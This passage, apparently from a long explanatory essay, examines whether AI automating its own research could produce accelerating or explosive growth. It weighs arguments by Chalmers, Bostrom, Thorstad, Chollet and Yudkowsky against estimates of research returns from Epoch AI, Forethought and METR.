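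Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its harness in seconds, but the harness is only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. AI could shorten each of these times, but probably not without limit.

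Suppose that every pass of Solomonoff's loop takes at least a month. The doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. After four years, when computer speed becomes infinite in the original version, computers are only 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later, they are about 262,000 times as fast. Ruling out a singularity therefore removes very little of what people worry about. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade's progress.

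He describes one plausible course. Efficiency grows exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially as automation shortens the time each generation takes. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and finally levels off as the system approaches some ceiling. This assumes that each generation brings the same percentage gain. If the percentage kept rising, growth would keep accelerating, though still without a singularity.

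Monthly growth could therefore rise from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and keep rising like that forever without producing a singularity, though someone using the standard model might conclude that one was coming. No measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out singular growth, because the theorem depends on what happens over all future passes. Ord treats an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. In a conversation with podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, though he didn't dismiss the possibility.

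### The choice of scale

Claims about returns also depend on what A measures. Suppose that a chess program gains 100 points of Elo, the standard rating for players, every year, while its opponent stays the same. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so, ignoring draws:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
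| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but Elo rises steadily, the odds of winning grow exponentially, and the chance of winning has almost stopped rising by year 8. Ord observes that researchers often call progress in chess linear because they measure it in Elo, which is the logarithm of a player's strength with some constants added. Whether returns to intelligence diminish may likewise depend on the choice of scale.

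This is one reason the standard model uses software efficiency, which has a natural scale. Doubling it means the same hardware does twice as much work. The threshold for *r* is 1 only on that scale. If someone measured the square of efficiency instead, every *r* would double, and growth would accelerate only above 2. Epoch AI gives a related warning about its own estimates, some of which concern how efficiently AI systems train or how much data they need, rather than how efficiently they run.

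Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity goes to infinity at some date, its logarithm does too, so switching from the odds to Elo can't hide or create a singularity. Switching to a measure that has a maximum can make a difference, however. For example, if a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until one day it makes none, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, while its reliability only reaches 100 per cent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how something is measured.

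METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has the same problem. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of that kind at any length, but it might still be unable to learn from experience or have an original idea. Even with unlimited software efficiency, a system might fall short of the human level in fields where no program can check the answers.

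Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as finding ways to train models more efficiently, from "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop depends only on the narrow kind, so it could accelerate for some time while AI improved much more slowly at everything else, just as programming ability might improve rapidly on its own in Chalmers's example.

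### Several technologies at once

Holding hardware fixed makes acceleration harder to achieve. Suppose again that *r* is 0.8, but that the amount of hardware doubles every year. Each doubling of software efficiency takes about 2.38 times as much research as the last. The more efficient software doubles the AI workforce, and three months of hardware growth supplies the remaining factor of 1.19. Efficiency therefore settles into doubling every three months, faster than at the start, and keeps that pace as long as the hardware keeps growing.

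If AI helps to improve hardware as well as software, the two can accelerate together even when neither could alone. For example, *r* might be 0.8 for software and 0.4 for chips, with λ at 1 and the same AI workforce researching both. When the total research done so far doubles, software becomes 1.74 times as efficient and chips 1.32 times. Together, these gains make the workforce 2.3 times as large. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it sooner. In this simple case, growth accelerates if the two values of *r* add up to more than 1.

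*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) generalises this idea to a model in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

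Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself:

| Loop | Probability |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 50% |
| Better chip technology | About 65% |
| Producing more chips | About 80% |

These are the writers' judgements, not measurements. They concern whether each loop would accelerate and give little indication of when. The loops with the best chances of accelerating involve building factories and installing new equipment, so they probably have the longest generation times. A software loop could run many times while a single chip factory was being built.

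## The argument that improvements get harder to find, and the replies

Growth equations give the condition for self-improvement to speed up, but they don't show whether AI will meet it. Chalmers and Bostrom each gave reasons to expect that it will. Thorstad found both arguments too weak, mainly because good ideas get harder to find as a field progresses.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

According to the proportionality thesis, a designer that is 10 per cent more intelligent can design machines that are at least 10 per cent more intelligent, so the gains don't shrink from one generation to the next.

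Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold for ever. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, gains of 10 per cent per generation reach it within 49 generations, and the thesis can fail after that. It can also fail for most kinds of AI, as long as it holds for one kind that people can build.

He supports the thesis first by arguing that a system with 10 per cent more ability would make all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, so he expects the next gain to be well above 10 per cent. Second, he compares Turing with an average person. He thinks they differed relatively little in their capacity to design things, yet Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important.

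Thorstad replies that the first point merely restates the thesis. The second is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. He also distinguishes intelligence from design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design skill alone, but Turing's computers had little or none, so they didn't design better machines in turn. A person who could design a computer was also perhaps far better at design than the average person, rather than slightly better.

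These objections defeat the Turing example. Another problem is that proportionality requires a ratio between what two designers can produce, and there is no ratio between a computer and nothing. But Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis, and he calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He also argues that even if gains in intelligence soon ran out, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

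### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* starts from a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit.

Suppose that a system's developers, working alone, would double its intelligence in 18 months. The system then becomes able to contribute as much design effort as they do. From that point its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence, while theirs stays the same. The result depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

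| Intelligence, compared with the start | Recalcitrance halves when intelligence doubles | Recalcitrance stays the same | Recalcitrance doubles when intelligence doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15.4 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 17.97 months | 13.5 years | About 2,150 years |
| Infinite | 18 months | Never | Never |

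The times in the first column match Thorstad's figures for Bostrom's model. The other two columns start at the same pace and differ only in recalcitrance, so Bostrom's conclusion depends almost entirely on his reasons for expecting recalcitrance to fall.

His reason comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months with constant effort, roughly in line with progress in hardware and software. Each doubling would then add twice as many units of capacity as the one before for the same work, so the work per unit would halve each time.

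Thorstad objects that the effort was far from constant. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going only by putting in far more labour and money. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

For transistors, that conclusion doesn't follow. The effort per *doubling* rose eighteen-fold, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per *unit*. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom was wrong that effort stayed constant, but if transistor counts measured intelligence, intelligence in his model would still go to infinity with the corrected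 figures, only later. Thorstad's case against the model therefore depends on his other objection, that intelligence grows far more slowly than the number of transistors.

Bostrom also describes five developments that could keep recalcitrance low. Programmers might quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain, a system might absorb the Library of Congress, or its owners might run it on better hardware. A single software insight might produce superintelligence in one leap, or a system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over its own improvement. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but doubts that they would achieve enough. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that "this knowledge has only taken us so far". He thinks the last two restate what Bostrom has to prove.

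### The burden of proof

Thorstad has five general reasons to doubt that an AI's intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for long:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

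He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. This starting probability matters a great deal. Evidence that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false would raise the claim's probability from 1 per cent to only 9 per cent, but from 20 per cent to 71 per cent.

Thorstad supports a low starting point with an example from population research. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population, whose growth had been speeding up for centuries. The curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and a United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

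The same history can support a higher starting point. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth in world output has accelerated a good deal over the past 10,000 years. For most of that time, higher output led to more people, more equipment and better technology, all of which raised output again. The loop weakened when richer societies began to have fewer children. If AI could do people's work, higher output could again add workers by paying for more computers. Accelerating growth would then be a return to an old pattern, although that pattern took thousands of years, compared with 18 months in Bostrom's model.

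### Falling research productivity

Thorstad's second reason is his pond without restocking, and he gives evidence from three fields:

| Field | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | 1971 to 2014 | Research productivity fell eighteen-fold |
| Medicines | 1950s to 2000s | New drugs approved in the United States per $1 billion of research fell from over 40 to less than one |
| Farming | 1971 to 1991 | Developed countries spent over 60 per cent more on research, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent |

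He doubts that replacing human researchers with AI would change this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from who works on it. He allows that AI could help somewhat, since human productivity falls partly because each new researcher has more to learn, and AI is good at holding large amounts of knowledge.

The semiconductor figures also support the best reply. Research productivity fell for four decades, but chips still improved exponentially because research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year. Companies increased that effort by hiring more engineers, whereas in an automated loop the improved systems would supply it themselves. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 41 per cent a year, and a research workforce growing at that rate would have far outpaced the rising difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of an intelligence explosion already include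 diminishing returns.

The figures for drugs and crops are less relevant than they look. A new heart drug doesn't help anybody find the next drug, so these fields show how quickly research can get harder but lack a feedback loop that could offset this. Stricter safety rules also made drugs more expensive to develop, regardless of how many good ideas remained.

The reply assumes that extra copies of an AI researcher count as extra researchers. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Davidson co-wrote in defence of the hypothesis, one reader argued that they don't, because copies share blind spots and science often advances through disagreement between different people. Davidson's co-author replied that a company hiring more engineers soon runs out of excellent ones, whereas every copy of a talented engineer is as good as the original and can later specialise. Both points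 are sound. Extra copies probably help a lot when there are many separate tasks, and less when the problem needs a new approach.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a broader reply in a 2023 review of the economics of automation. They argued that growth could accelerate even if returns to research fall steeply, provided that AI can replace human labour throughout the economy. If machines and AI workers produce everything, including more machines and AI workers, and technology stays fixed, the economy doubles at regular intervals, say every four years. If ideas are so hard to find that each doubling raises productivity by only 7 per cent, the second doubling takes 3.7 years and the tenth 2.2. In this simple model, growth still goes to infinity after about 60 years.

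Even slow technical progress is enough to accelerate growth here, because the economy would grow exponentially without any. The argument is therefore a strong reply to the claim that harder ideas must prevent acceleration, but it requires factories, energy and raw materials to expand along with the AI workforce. In a software loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, better ideas have to provide all the growth.

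### Linear gains from exponential computing

Thorstad's fifth reason relies on a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues. They looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling underground oil reservoirs. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time, while performance improved only linearly.

Thorstad also points to hardware, where the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which few people would believe. Anyone who does believe it has to explain what "intelligence" means here and why multiplying it again would give a machine extraordinary powers.

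This objection succeeds against a common description of superintelligence as a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person. On a scale like Elo, where steady progress takes exponentially more computing power, a thousandfold increase is out of reach. But a linear gain on such a scale can be enough for a machine to far outperform people. The best chess programs have ratings only about 1.2 times as high as Carlsen's record, and no human player can compete with them.

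Self-improvement depends mainly on how a linear gain affects the supply of research. If each advance takes twice as much work to find as the one before, the tenth takes 512 times as much as the first. Anyone who counted advances would then see linear progress from exponentially growing effort, as Thompson and colleagues did.

| Effect of each advance on the AI workforce | Workforce when the search for the tenth advance begins | Time to find the tenth advance |
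|---|---|---|
| Adds as many researchers as there were at the start | 10 times as large | 51 times as long as the first |
| Doubles it | 512 times as large | The same as the first |
| Triples it | 19,683 times as large | About 1/38 as long as the first |

Thompson and colleagues' results fit all three rows equally well, because progress in chess or weather forecasting doesn't enlarge the workforce that produces it. The results make slow self-improvement more likely only if AI research works like the first row. Gains in software efficiency don't work that way, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, however hard that doubling was to find. Improvements in the quality of a model's ideas might be closer to the first row.

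### Loops that levelled off

Chollet made a broader argument from history in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He points out that many ordinary systems improve or expand themselves. Better factory robots can make better factory robots, a larger empire can raise a larger army, and an investor can reinvest profits. None of them grows explosively, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or opponents push back.

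He considers science the closest parallel to a self-improving AI and thinks scientific progress is linear. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics is not moving much faster than it did in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers spend longer in education and work in narrower fields.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. He rejects the general rule because the world economy is a self-improving system and has grown exponentially, and he argues that when one input falls behind, people usually find a way round it. He broadly agrees that science has progressed linearly in recent decades, but he blames badly run institutions and the inability to copy knowledge between human brains. If AI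 researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, he would expect much faster progress, perhaps 50 times as fast, even if physical experiments didn't speed up.

Economic growth refutes Chollet's rule, but it is poor evidence for an explosion, because an economy growing 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double. The factor of 50 is a guess, and Yudkowsky offers little evidence that institutions are to blame for the pace of science. The copies of Claude that rewrote Bun got in one another's way without any bureaucracy. His best evidence on this point is a chess game in which Kasparov alone beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. This suggests that people combine their thinking inefficiently, so the small gains from adding more scientists may be a poor guide to the gains from better AI.

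Chollet also suggests that improving the parts of a mind brings diminishing returns, because more capable parts are harder to co-ordinate. Yudkowsky had discussed this kind of problem in a 2013 paper on returns to cognitive investment. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge a brain only while the benefit of a little more tissue justifies the energy it uses. Our ancestors' brains kept growing over the past few million years, so Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of extra tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving and could make better use of it.

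If he is right, returns to brain size didn't start to diminish as brains approached their present size. But the growth has other possible causes. Cooking and meat made it easier to get the energy a large brain needs. Extra intelligence may also have been valuable mainly for outwitting other people, in which case its benefit reflects success against rivals rather than success at solving problems.

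The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a more precise example in a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and compilers are programs too, so a compiler can compile itself. Suppose programmers write a new compiler whose output runs twice as fast as the old one's output. Built with the old compiler, the new one takes ten minutes to compile its own code, and this produces a version that does the same job in five minutes. When that version compiles the code again, it produces an exact copy of itself, so there is no further speedup.

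Chiang's example shows that applying a method to itself isn't the same as finding a better method. To improve the compiler further, the programmers have to think of a new way to speed up code. The AI researcher in Good's argument can do that, unlike a compiler, so the example doesn't refute Good. It is a better warning about a model that trains on its own text with nothing to check whether the text is right.

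*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives an example of a product that does help design its successor. Engineers design chips with demanding software, and better chips run that software faster, but this has never led to runaway progress in chip design. The essay explains such cases with a hypothetical company that spends $10 million a year on making widgets and pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost and can't fund a growing series of improvements.

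The widget example depends heavily on the company's size. If the company spent $1 billion a year, the same discovery would save $30 million a year and pay for itself in two months. A developer who finds a more efficient way to run AI is in a position like the larger company's, because the developer can apply it to every computer at once. Chip design is a fairer comparison, but engineers still did most of the thinking, so faster software sped up only part of the work. That makes it better evidence about partly automated research than about research that no longer needs people.

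### Strong and weak versions

Thorstad concedes that the growing difficulty of finding ideas may not seriously hinder research that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He disputes the claim that accelerating growth will raise intelligence by many orders of magnitude.

To see the difference, suppose that the first generation of AI improves on its maker by 10 per cent and that each later gain is 5 per cent smaller than the last, so the second is 9.5 per cent and the third about 9. After ten generations, ability is 2.2 times its starting level, not far below the 2.6 times that steady 10 per cent gains would produce. In the long run, however, it levels off at about seven times the starting level, while steady gains would take it past a thousand times that level after 73 generations.

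*Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one on similar grounds. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and is much less vulnerable to the objections. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon change AI models in ways that matter for safety.

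Several of the objections apply only to the strong version of the claim. Physical limits rule out infinite growth but leave room for growth far beyond the human level. The slow rise of intelligence with computing power counts against a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person, but not against one that people can't compete with. Weaker claims also need less evidence, since ten years of progress in two years is a much less extraordinary prediction than a thousandfold increase in 18 months.

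Thorstad suspects that the weak version is partly a retreat. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, he complains that defenders of the hypothesis keep moving to weaker versions when someone challenges them. The complaint is fair when they keep the conclusions of the strong version. For example, Bostrom's claim that a single project could dominate the world relies on a takeoff too fast for anyone else to catch up or respond. If progress is slower, rivals and governments have time to act, and the claim needs a new argument. The complaint doesn't apply to Chalmers, who in 2010 already allowed decades for each step and used "singularity" without implying that anything becomes infinite.

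The weak version could still fail if the difficulty of finding improvements rose steeply from the start, as in Chalmers's own example, where each gain is half the size of the one before.

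## What measurements say about the returns to AI research

People have been improving AI software for decades, so past progress gives some idea of how quickly improvements get harder to find. Estimates of *r*, the returns to research, fall on both sides of 1. A fully automated loop would speed up if *r* were above 1. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers count progress and effort. More direct evidence became available in 2026 from companies that use AI in their own research.

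### Two growth rates

In the growth equation, the growth rate of software efficiency is θ × E^λ ÷ A^β. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort was rising, the extra effort must have exactly made up for the increasing difficulty. In that case, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

*r* = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of effort

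Forethought gives a simple example for computer algorithms in general. On problems with large amounts of data, the median type of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year over several decades. Programming jobs in the United States increased about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, and computer science degrees increased 20 to 25 times, so effort grew by roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of 4. The exact figure is closer to 3.6, because at those rates efficiency doubles every 2.8 years and effort every 10.2.

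Forethought warns against relying on this number. Most programmers don't work on faster algorithms, and if the number who do had grown by 20 per cent a year, *r* would be only about 1.4. The 28 per cent also depends heavily on which types of algorithm were sampled. Nearly half of them hardly improved, and with a few more of those, the median would have been close to zero.

### Estimates by field

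Epoch AI made more careful estimates for five kinds of software. The table gives Epoch's central values, some of them as reported by Forethought, with the whole US economy for comparison.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Measure of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes to one program |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | Authors of relevant papers |
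| Computer vision | 1.4 | Authors of relevant papers |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Authors of relevant papers |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | Authors of relevant papers |
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Research across the economy |

The chess figure has the best data. Developers of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, test each proposed change and estimate how many Elo points it adds. Epoch AI converted those points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and used the tests as its measure of effort. The figure is only slightly more than one standard error (0.15) below 1. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the true value is above 1.

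For the other four fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years. One number can't show whether the growth equation fits the field, and it leaves a lot of uncertainty, with a 90 per cent range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess, while Forethought prefers computer vision because it is closer to modern AI.

All five central values are well above the one for the US economy, so the record of research in general probably understates the returns to software research. Returns in computer hardware have been higher still. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, though it thinks this may be somewhat too high.

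### From old software to an automated laboratory

Forethought starts from the *r* of 1.4 for computer vision and makes several adjustments. That figure covers only training efficiency. Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by writing better programs to run them, and these gains multiply those from training. Forethought thinks they might up to double *r*. Models also learn to do new things, which efficiency doesn't fully capture. This might double *r* again. After the adjustments, Forethought's best guess for *r* is 1 to 4.

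These gains come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. For a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. The adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to change whether the estimate implies an intelligence explosion or progress that peters out.

A range of 0.5 to 2 for *r* includes very different futures. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take more than 500 years if *r* is 0.5, five years if it is 1, and 20 months if it is 2.

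Software can still improve quickly at first when *r* is low. In Forethought's example, where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

### How fast AI software improves

Language models matter more to this question than chess programs or image classifiers, but their progress is hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates for the main stage of training have this requirement falling by a factor of about 1.1 to 300 each year, including margins of error. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones.

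The next table shows how much this affects *r* if research effort has been tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. The last column is a simple calculation from the other figures.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with the data and model size fixed | 1.6 times | 0.4 |
| Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) | The main stage of training | 3 times | 1.0 |
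| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, including better data | About 10 times | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Matching an ability that another model already has | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest figure. Epoch AI's figure is a best guess, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year, which would put *r* between 0.6 and 3.6.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power in 2023 to 2025. Some of that progress may come from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's ability with 3 per cent of the computing power. A laboratory trying to build the most capable model has no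 stronger model to learn from, so catch-up progress probably overstates how fast an automated laboratory could advance.

### Counting the effort

Research effort is also hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in spending on computing power at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies an *r* of 1 if effort tripled each year, but 0.8 if it quadrupled.

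Spending is only a rough guide, however. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so computing power grows faster than spending on it. Some of that power serves customers rather than researchers. The number of employees is a rough guide too, since a growing company also hires salespeople and lawyers.

Companies also use ideas from universities and from other branches of AI. If this outside research has grown more slowly than their own, leaving it out overstates the growth in total effort and makes the estimate of *r* too low. Counting only published papers could have the opposite effect in recent years. Companies now keep much of their best work secret, so the count could miss some of the growth in effort and make the estimate too high.

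### Gains that came with bigger computers

A new method may help a large model much more than a small one. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older network, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a training budget of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that budget, so its advantage roughly quadrupled without any new invention.

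When companies train ever larger models, the usual method counts this growing advantage as new progress in software. In an automated loop with fixed hardware, the advantage would stop growing. The effect could be large. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms produced a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the most important inventions of that period on small models and surveyed the rest in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Because *r* depends on the logarithm of the gain, and the logarithm of 100 is 46 per cent of the logarithm of 22,000, an *r* of 1.4 based on the larger figure would fall to about 0.6 or less.

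This is perhaps the best evidence that historical estimates of *r* are too high for a loop without new chips, but it is far from conclusive. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to models trained with 100,000 times as many. Epoch AI also notes that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which an advantage of scale can't explain.

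Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that past progress may understate what researchers could find if computing power stopped growing. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have larger computers. Without that prospect, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of the computers they already had.

### Better data

Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency rose tenfold each year, the newer model's software would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI thinks better training data accounts for much of the progress that the design changes don't explain. Developers used to train on largely unsorted web pages. They now filter the text, have models write more of it, and pay specialists to prepare examples for the tasks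 they care about. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Estimates of *r* based on papers or laboratory staff leave out most of the people who prepare data, even though they are part of the research effort. If their number has grown faster than the rest of the research workforce, *r* is lower than estimated.

Whether progress through data could continue in an automated loop depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering the web was probably a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about the exercises models practise on after their main training, since AI could help design those, at least where a computer can mark the answers.

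### Returns that get worse

Even an accurate estimate of *r* describes only past returns. Software on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever, so *r* must eventually fall to zero. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this by making returns worsen as software approaches its limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* falls by 0.1 with every tenfold gain in efficiency. A field with an *r* of 1.4 would then reach the threshold of 1 after a 10,000-fold gain, which would take four years at Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year. The computer vision estimate uses data from 2012 to 2022, so on these assumptions it would already be out of date. If *r* fell by only 0.02 each time, it would still be 1.32 after the same four years. No estimate for AI software is precise enough to distinguish these two cases.

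### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by estimating how much extra research a better model makes possible. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher on it, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also take *r* to be about 1, which means each doubling requires twice as much research as the last. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, a model that is 4.5 points better must therefore enable a laboratory to do more than twice as much research, or roughly 15 per cent more for each point.

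Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and a METR study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. To meet the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive.

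The threshold depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing, however. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain each year. Other estimates would move it a long way:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Extra research needed for each point |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 36% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With Epoch AI's figure of tenfold software progress a year, Anthropic's 9 per cent a point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the fourfold productivity estimate is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues themselves say. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which is 2 to 4 per cent a point if they started from no gain. Acceleration would therefore be self-sustaining only if the high estimates of software progress and productivity are both correct.

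Research also needs computing power as well as people, so a gain in engineers' productivity need not produce an equal gain in a laboratory's output. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling it raises the total by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent a point. How well extra labour can replace computing power is uncertain, and Whitfill and Wu reached no firm answer in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

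Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the effect. Older research on how developers trade larger models against more computing time implies that one extra point makes each AI researcher 15 to 30 per cent more useful. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the effect on the whole laboratory. At those values, the share would have to be between half and all of research spending to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could be a rise from 0.1 to 10 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

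The average also doesn't show whether the rate has changed recently. If engineers were 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen, the rate over the second half would be 14 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will accelerate soon.

In a note published by METR, where they work, two of the paper's authors discuss several things that might make an acceleration fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They describe the paper's calculation as very loose and a first draft. The note doesn't contradict the paper, because someone can think an outcome unlikely without ruling it out.

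### Automated work and faster progress

Reports on AI use inside laboratories often give the share of tasks that AI does. That share can be high while research speeds up very little. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent writing code, 30 planning and interpreting results, and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI instantly writes 80 per cent of the code, the project takes 84 days, and the team finishes about 1.2 times as many projects a year. If AI instantly writes all of it, the team finishes 1.25 times as many. AI's share of tasks can also rise because people give it extra tasks that they would not have done themselves.

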